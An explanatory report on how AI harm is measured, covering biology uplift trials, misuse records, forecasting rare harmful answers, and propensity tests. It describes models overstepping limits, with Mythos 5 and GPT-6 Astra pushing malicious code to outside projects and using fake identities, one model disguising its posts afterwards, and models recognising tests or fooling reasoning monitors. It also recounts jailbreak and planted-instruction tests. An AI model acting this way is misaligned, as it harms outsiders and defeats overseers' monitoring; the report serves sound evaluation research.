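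The harm chatbots add also depends on what people would have found without them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and an expert NPR consulted said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. As an invented example, suppose a million people ask chatbots about voting, 5.9% get a misleading answer, and one in ten of those acts on it without checking. The chatbots have then misled 5,900 people, which is 1,900 more than if search engines would have misled 4,000.

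### Trials that measure uplift

Randomised trials include that comparison from the start. The largest on practical biology is the 153-person trial mentioned earlier, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have access to the internet only.

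Participants in both groups got broad goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques. They had to work out how to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a laboratory virus, three tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They also did two supporting tasks, in pipetting and measurement.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. If 6.6% is the true rate for people with only the internet, the top of the interval corresponds to about 17% for people with a model. The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but this does not establish that AI gives novices no help.

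The interval is wide because the work proved harder than the researchers had expected. They planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 640 participants, more than four times as many as this one had.

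Partial progress gives some evidence that the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

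On written tasks, by contrast, the gains were large. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology questions and coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The groups were small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 people with scientific training did the coding problems.

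Participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference between the results. A more likely explanation is that a model can largely answer a written question by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices who used them, so some participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answer. In a laboratory, somebody still has to keep the cells alive and free of contamination. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

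The written questions also came from experts, so novices already had the right technical terms to give the model. In the laboratory, they first had to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't use the models as well as they could have, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis. The laboratory sessions totalled 156 hours, and this longer period may also have helped people with only the internet catch up. The head start in growing cells fits this explanation, though neither study tested it.

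The laboratory trial only partly represents everyday conditions. Its participants were ordinary novices, but the models ran without their safety filters, and the researchers supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. Removing the filters makes success more likely than with the public product, though perhaps not by much, since 89.6% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The trial isn't a worst-case test either, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as one, because a more skilled user with better software might gain much more.

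Neither study can show what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. In the laboratory, models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools already reduce such errors. Their results appeared six months after the last session, a long delay at the current rate of progress. Organisers could shorten it by keeping a laboratory and a test plan ready and repeating the same tasks with each new generation of models.

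### Records of misuse and attacks

In both studies, researchers recruited people and gave them a task, so neither could show how many people attempt anything harmful of their own accord. Evaluators have to look at records of real misuse to find that out. AI companies can search their own traffic, and some publish what they find. After the midterms, for example, Anthropic reported that election-related misuse of Claude had remained rare.

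A company can count only the misuse it detects, and rare misuse is hard to pick out automatically. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is an attempt at serious misuse, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In 100 million conversations, the filter would catch 900 of the 1,000 attempts and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The company's published count then depends heavily on how many flags its staff can review and what they count as misuse.

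Monitoring can also have gaps that nobody intended. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months of exchanges with the company's contractors. A filter that is off can't flag anything, so a lack of alerts from those exchanges is no evidence that nobody asked for dangerous help. The contractors weren't the general public, and the gap doesn't mean that anyone misused the model. But anyone whose estimate of harm assumes that safeguards were on should check that they were.

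Company records also leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Evidence about those users has to come from victims and the agencies that help them, such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In the chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) of its annual review, the NCSC says AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks, while attackers' goals will probably stay much the same.

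On 24 November 2026, the UK cyber agency said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining hacking software built for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Resold access also complicates company records, because the account may belong to the reseller rather than the attacker.

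These attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC said their AI agents had only tools that a typical attacker could already get. But the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost less. The main change in the chain from capability to harm was therefore probably the number of attacks people could carry out, which an evaluation that tested only for new hacking abilities could have missed. The NCSC also said that good basic security would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, so the chance that defences fail still varies a great deal between organisations.

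Attacks of this kind are currently noisy, so defenders can easily detect them. This may distort the statistics, since quiet attacks are less likely to be counted. Even when a victim notices a break-in, investigators may not be able to tell whether the attacker used AI. If 1,000 AI-assisted attacks take place, victims notice half, investigators recognise the AI in 30% of those, and 40% of the recognised cases reach the authorities, the official record will contain 60 attacks. If investigators then learn to recognise AI in 60% of cases, the record will double to 120 with no change in the number of attacks.

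Records also arrive late. On 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC described the marked rise, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, although companies were finding far more of them. The two statements are about different things, and attackers could have used AI for attacks they would otherwise have made by hand. But the annual review behind Martin's report covered only the year to 31 August, so a reader who relied on it in early November would have missed a change that began in September.

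Analysts can partly correct for delay if they know how long cases usually take to come to light. Suppose they learn of 50% of attacks within one month and 90% within six. If they know of 60 attacks from six months ago and 40 from last month, the raw count has fallen. Dividing each count by the share that should have come to light by now gives estimates of about 67 and 80, which is a rise. The correction fails if attackers become harder to detect, because the old delays no longer apply.

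A percentage can also mislead by staying steady while the number of cases grows. If researchers record 50,000 software flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploit 1% of them in both years, the number of exploited flaws doubles from 500 to 1,000.

Even that number is a poor measure of harm, because it counts flaws rather than victims. Attackers might use one flaw against ten companies and another against ten thousand. They may also not exploit some of this year's flaws until next year. And some serious weaknesses, such as an access key left where anyone can find it, may never appear in a list of software flaws. A steady share of exploited flaws would therefore be compatible with the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported.

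### Forecasting rare harmful answers

Some harms are too rare to show up in any of this evidence until a product has very many users. If a model gives a seriously harmful answer to one query in ten million, a test with 1,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of finding one. At a billion queries a day, the same model gives about 100 such answers daily. By the 3 ÷ n formula from the previous section, testers would need about 30 million harmless answers in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in ten million.

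*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each query by estimating the probability *p* that it produces the harmful behaviour, even if the researchers never see it happen. Models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal once might still get a harmful answer one time in a million. The researchers can estimate *p* by asking the same question many times and counting the harmful answers, or by calculating from the model's own word probabilities how likely it is to write a particular harmful sentence. The calculation takes much less computing, but it misses answers that give the same information in different words.

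They then rank the queries by *p* and look at how fast the risk grows towards the top of the list. For this they convert each probability into a score:

**score = −log(−log p)**

For the riskiest queries, the score rises by about the same amount each time the researchers look at a group ten times rarer. If one query in *n* has at least a certain score, then:

**log(1/n) = a × score + b**

The researchers find *a* and *b* by fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest queries in the sample. They extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release and convert the score back into a probability. The invented example below illustrates this with two measured points.

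| How rare the query is | Chance that it gets a harmful answer | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The measured chances of a harmful answer are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank by a third, from −6 to −4, when the group became ten times rarer. The forecast assumes that the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold step, to about −2.7 and then −1.8. Even the worst of the 1,000 test queries would probably need thousands of repetitions to produce a harmful answer, so none of them looks alarming. Among 100,000 queries, however, about one should need only around 60 repetitions.

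If each query gets a single reply, the chance of at least one harmful answer follows from the earlier formula for repeated attempts, with a separate probability for each query:

**chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)**

A million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each would produce at least one harmful answer about 63% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The average error was larger, about a factor of 50, because a minority of forecasts were much further off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical method did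 so 72% of the time. Underestimates matter because they could lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

These forecasts are good enough to warn a developer about a problem, but too rough to estimate expected harm reliably. The researchers tested the method only on releases up to 1,000 times larger than the sample. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating a thousand times further than that. The researchers think the pattern would hold, but this is hard to check because it would take billions of test queries.

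The method also assumes that people will keep asking the kinds of questions in the sample. But attackers usually reword queries that fail and may post successful ones online, so a query that was one in 100,000 could quickly become common. Developers can reduce this problem by sampling recent real traffic and repeating the forecast as that traffic changes, which Jones and colleagues suggest as a form of monitoring.

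Everyday conditions therefore have a worst case too. Even with safeguards on and no professional testers involved, some users of a product with a billion queries a day will happen on its most dangerous answers, and a few will keep asking until they get them. Someone who repeats a question with a 1-in-60 chance 60 times has a 64% chance of getting a harmful answer at least once. The harm from 100 such answers a day depends on what they contain. If they give wrong drug doses, they put up to 100 patients at risk each day. If they explain part of how to make a weapon, most of the people who receive them may lack the materials or the intention to use them, but one person who has both could do more damage than all the wrong doses together.

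## Testing what models do without being asked

In those examples, someone asked for the harmful answer. A model can also do harm while working on a permitted task, because the person who sets the task usually specifies the goal and leaves the method to the model. Whether the model then breaks a rule or deceives someone to reach the goal is a matter of propensity. The cheating AISI found in its cyber tests was a mild case of such misbehavior. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that testing propensity requires finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, which is much harder than finding out what it can do.

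A capability test sometimes shows by accident what a model does without being asked. Evaluators give the model a difficult goal, powerful tools and a lot of time, and score only whether it succeeds. If there is a forbidden way to reach the goal and the model is skilled enough to use it, evaluators can see from the transcript whether it did.

The result is hard to place. The conditions are artificial, since the safeguards are off and the task itself is an attack. But nobody requested the forbidden behaviour, so a shortage of malicious users wouldn't make it rare. The chain from capability to harm needs different first terms:

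**unrequested harm per year = tasks per year × share of tasks with a harmful shortcut × chance the model takes it × chance defences fail × damage per success**

A test can measure the third factor, but only for the kind of task the evaluators chose.

### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, carried out in July 2026 to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The testers gave the models access to the open internet, which a human attacker would also have, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity). They didn't tell the models to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary.

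On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and within about an hour it had stopped all the runs. Staff then found 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had narrowly prevented it.

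Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%. That interval is too narrow because the runs weren't independent, as one agent left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, which probably raised the rate. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had the instructions it needed.

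AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August. It warned that it had seen only a few events under very specific conditions and couldn't say how likely they were elsewhere. It also didn't know to what extent the model had believed its targets were part of a fictional exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as responding that evaluators needed a broader conversation about how to test such agents safely.

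UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was ready to resume most of its testing. It had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and revised the design of its tests and their environments. These precautions also limit what a capability test can reveal by accident. A model that can't reach outsiders can't attack them, so evaluators have to simulate the outsiders to study that behaviour safely.

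### Replaying the incident

AISI and Anthropic both published analyses of the incident on 23 October. Mythos 5 had written during the test that the people it was targeting were invented characters, so they needed to know whether it had made an honest mistake. If it had good grounds for that belief, clearer instructions might be enough to prevent a repeat.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI by replaying the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They took a summary of Mythos 5's work up to just before it submitted the malicious code, and corrected wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the internet was real. They let the model continue from there, while another AI model generated the outside world's responses. In separate runs,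 they asked Mythos 5 directly whether the attack would harm anyone.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. After the researchers added a section with instructions not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

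The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. It treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a bot, although many human programmers use them. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. Ordinary confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction, so the researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task.

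Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in only three: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic had already changed its mind about similar evidence. In July, it described the break-ins from its own tests as closer to operational failures because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that what Claude said did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. In one experiment, its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs that the model had seen during its incident, one at a time and without the rest of the task.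 The copies were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

In Anthropic's incidents, each model worked alone and didn't try to hide what it had done. Mythos 5 went further in AISI's tests, editing its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged them. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considered this behaviour severe.

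### The GPT-6 Astra simulations

A replay begins from a single incident, so it shows little about how often a model would misbehave in other tasks. AISI had built a broader test in September for GPT-6 Astra, the model that had met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios. An AI model wrote them with guidance on what tends to bring out such behaviour. In each, the tested model faces a hard hacking exercise with a specified target. Earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to have been left open by accident. Claude Opus 5 simulated most of the computers and people involved, so no command reached a real system. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with cyber safeguards off.

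GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Some runs reached their limit while the model was still at an earlier stage, so all the rates might have been higher with more time. Without the older models for comparison, it would have been much harder to tell whether the 29% reflected the scenarios more than the model.

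The researchers also tested whether clearer limits would help. They took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often and added a ten-word sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). This is a large effect, but the true rate on those scenarios with the added sentence could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. Neither percentage applies to the full set of scenarios, because these ten were the worst.

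In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. No human was there to reply, so the software sent its standard message telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. The model treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. A real supervisor might have refused, so the set-up may have raised the rate. But leaving an agent running overnight with automatic replies creates much the same situation.

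By contrast, OpenAI reports that across its alignment tests as a whole, Astra tends to break safety and security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol does. Both findings could be right, because AISI was looking for one severe behaviour in one kind of task.

A simulation also makes the behaviour harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra often wrote that parts of its environment weren't real, and it was sometimes correct. If it attacked because it thought no real person was involved, the 29% overstates what it would do on the real internet. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the attacks but still find the behaviour concerning. The model sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. It also claimed to find flaws in the simulation that didn't exist, and once dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted 63 characters. The attacks also broke its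 instructions, whether or not the targets were real.

In October, Järviniemi and colleagues reported results from this test for eight models.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
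| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be impractical, so a more skilled model with the same propensity might have carried one out. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model filled its context window in 153 of 200 runs.

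### Why newer models behaved better

AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models they tested and that later Claude models did better. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident from its own tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from newer models recognising tests more often.

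Anthropic proposed the training explanation in September, as a hypothesis. It found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of the training. Because Anthropic changed the training and measured the effect, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of old and new models. However, the test measured biased reasoning, not attacks, and a model might have recognised that test too.

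Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models mentioned it far more often. Models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of training from that of awareness, so they don't rule out that training made a difference.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it sounds. Anthropic also advises caution about its replication, in which the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. A better experiment would vary only how often one model suspects it is being tested, and measure whether its attack rate changes. Until someone does that, the fall from 60% to nearly zero is good evidence that newer models behave better in this test, but weaker evidence that they would do so in real use.

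### When a model recognises a test

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. If it thinks its targets are simulated, it may behave worse than it would in real use, because nobody seems to be at risk. If it thinks evaluators are checking its conduct, it may behave better, and the test can then miss a harmful tendency, much as sandbagging can make a test miss an ability.

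Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *r* when it doesn't recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises the test in a share *a* of runs, then:

**measured rate = r × (1 − a)**

If the true rate is 20% and the model recognises 90% of tests (*a* = 0.9), evaluators would measure 2%. If they knew *a*, they could divide by 1 − *a* to recover the true rate, but this doesn't help when the measured rate is zero. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. If it had recognised the test in 90% of those runs, only 30 would be informative, and the upper limit would be about 10%.

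Evaluators can't easily measure *a* either, because a model doesn't write down everything that affects its behaviour. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test in 2% of AISI's runs, but when researchers later asked it what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers included alignment. The question itself may have raised the suspicion. Researchers can also look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports such signs in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests.

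One remedy is to make the test more realistic. AISI used a model to run its simulations, and it gave that model tools for calculations it had been getting wrong and let it go back and correct mistakes that the tested model had noticed. In the October results, GPT-6 Astra still stated in 89% of runs that its tools' outputs were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models.

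Evaluators can also take a transcript of an earlier model's real work, cut it off partway, and let the new model continue. The opening is realistic because it happened, but evaluators still have to simulate the responses to whatever the new model does next. Old transcripts also can't include tasks that people won't attempt until a better model is available.

According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI reported that its models made statements about being in a simulation in 0.76% of traffic from real use inside the company. A model's claim to be in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it is in one. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model has made that claim.

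The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used realistic scenarios to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes an early round that tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI company. The researchers confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models often refused to help with the research, which left fewer chances to observe it. AISI tested newer models in 2026 and again found no unprompted sabotage, and Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help.

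AISI also ran a harsher version to test whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Estimating how often Mythos Preview would do this in practice requires multiplying the 7% by the chance that sabotage starts. If it started in one task in 10,000 (an invented figure), the model would continue it in 7 tasks per million. AISI warns that models' growing awareness of tests limits even these realistic methods.

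### Before calling a result typical

Whether a result like AISI's 9 in 43 is typical depends on the base rate, which is how often the behaviour occurs among all the occasions when it could. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have had internet access, so the rate was about 1 in 23,500. That is far below AISI's 21%, but in many of those transcripts the model may have had no real opportunity. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as serious. A rate based on that total would be even lower, but almost meaningless because the search was deliberately broad.

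A single sentence about scope in the prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's worst behaviour by more than four-fifths, so readers should check what the instructions allowed and whether the task had a permitted solution. Models also differ in how they respond to clearer information. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once the transcript contained signs that the attack was unauthorised, while Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

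Many people give open internet access to the agents they use for everyday programming, so a test that allows it is not necessarily a worst case. Such access would be less typical on a closed company network. It is more useful to list what the model could reach and change in the test, and compare that with what an ordinary user's agent can reach, than to label the access worst-case or everyday.

Safeguards can make a large difference. Anthropic estimates that the cyber classifiers in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and that a filter in its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Knowing that a product has a monitor is therefore not enough, since a monitor that relies on the model's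 own account can make the same mistake as the model.

Similarity to real tasks is the hardest condition to judge. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and AISI's investigators have no evidence about tasks outside cybersecurity. But an ordinary task can have a similar structure. An agent that has to repair a company's software overnight may find that it lacks a password but can get a colleague's. If people set agents 100 million tasks a year and one in 100,000 contains a harmful shortcut like this, a model that takes 1% of them would do so ten times a year, or 1,000 times if one task in 1,000 contains a shortcut. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how common these shortcuts are, and without one the 21% from July can't be used to forecast how often models will take them in ordinary use.

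## How governments announced test results in 2025 and 2026

When AISI disclosed the July incident, it warned that a few events under specific conditions couldn't show how likely such behaviour was under other conditions. Most people learn of a government test from a headline or a minister's summary, which can easily omit such a warning. Officials in the US and the UK faced this problem with three prominent results between September 2025 and December 2026, all at least partly from tests under harsher conditions than ordinary use.

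### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models on its own servers, so the results apply best to businesses that host the models themselves. They may overstate the risk to people who use DeepSeek's app if the company adds filters there.

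Only two of the main findings depended on deliberate attacks.

| Finding | Did the testers attack the model? |
|---|---|
| The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model | No |
| One American model performed about as well as the best DeepSeek model for 35% less on average | No |
| DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | No |
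| DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models | Yes, with a common technique for getting round refusals |
| Agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions from outsiders | Yes, with instructions planted in material the agents read |

The 94% figure overstates everyday harm because every request in the test was malicious and the testers worked around the refusals. It is useful to a business that wants to offer the public a chatbot based on DeepSeek, because some users will try the same well-known technique. It is much less useful for predicting what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker can retrain a model to stop refusing, as OpenAI's researchers had already done with gpt-oss, one of the American models. A compliant model is also less useful to an attacker if it is worse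 at the task, and CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were worse at hacking.

The hijacking result is closer to ordinary life, because the person at risk is an innocent user whose agent opens an email containing malicious instructions. But a ratio of 12 is hard to interpret on its own, because it would be the same if the agents followed 60% of malicious instructions instead of 5%, or 0.12% instead of 0.01%. The harm also depends on how often outsiders plant such instructions, which a simulation can't measure.

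The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That summary left out all the test conditions, and its only advice was to avoid foreign models. Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes open-weight models with their refusals removed, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware and was presenting weak refusals as a security threat. Hartford has an obvious interest in the matter, but the objection is fair. It doesn't refute the hijacking result, though, which is a security problem whether or not anyone at DeepSeek intended it.

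The evaluation supported the conclusion that DeepSeek's models were less capable than the best American ones and easier to trick. A company had good reason to be cautious about letting an agent built on one of them read its email. The evaluation gave no reason to think that using DeepSeek for homework put anyone in danger from hackers, although Lutnick's wording could easily leave that impression.

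CAISI's 2026 work on Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, was narrower, covering only cyber capabilities. CAISI did the work jointly with AISI and called it preliminary in the title. It mainly compared Kimi K3 with the newest frontier models, which is more useful for planning defences than a comparison between countries.

### AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI reported that the model completed the whole attack in three attempts and averaged 22 steps. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, a level of puzzle no model could solve before April 2025. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, but because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers there, the failure is weak evidence about whether it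 could attack industrial equipment.

Most of the conditions made the model look more dangerous than it would be to a well-run company. The testers told it to attack and gave it access to the network, which overstates the risk from an attacker who still has to get in. They had also built a weak route into the network for it to find, and a real network might not have a complete one. There were no defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Together, these conditions overstate the risk to a bank, but much less for a small firm with nobody monitoring its network. Other conditions understated the risk. AISI expected the model to get further with more than 100 million tokens, and a real attacker could have helped it past the steps where it got stuck.

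AISI's wording matched these conditions well. It described the model as "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once an attacker had access. "At least" left open the possibility that the model could do more, and the description of the targets made clear that the result did not apply to every company. AISI's advice was similarly modest. It told organisations to install security updates, control access, configure their systems securely and keep comprehensive logs, and referred them to Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic security.

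UK ministers also wrote an open letter to businesses. Such a letter can reach company directors who would never read a technical evaluation, so it matters whether it describes the test conditions. Writing to businesses was reasonable even on a cautious reading of the test, because weakly defended networks are common and their owners are the least likely to follow AI research.

At least one press report included the caveats but overstated AISI's conclusion. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* mentioned the missing defenders and tools and the lack of any penalty for triggering alerts, but it also said AISI had found that the model couldn't reliably attack hardened networks. AISI had written only that it couldn't say for sure whether the model could do so, because it hadn't tested the model on a hardened network.

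After the April failures, AISI published results in May for a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The Decoder's headline, "New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations", is accurate if one success is enough to clear a simulation and if readers know that there were only two simulations. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and had shortened that to 4.7 months in February. It said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though it remained unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

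### Whether the danger was overstated

Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 companies, officially for safety reasons. According to The Decoder, some critics thought this was excessive or a publicity move. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without leading to a catastrophe.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence and attributes part of the disagreement to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some comparisons used the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on several benchmarks, which were too easy to show a difference between them. No catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release, but it had been out for less than two months, which is too short a time to learn much about rare disasters.

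Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The index isn't fully independent of AISI's announcement because it includes AISI's cyber ranges, which contributed a lot to the jump.

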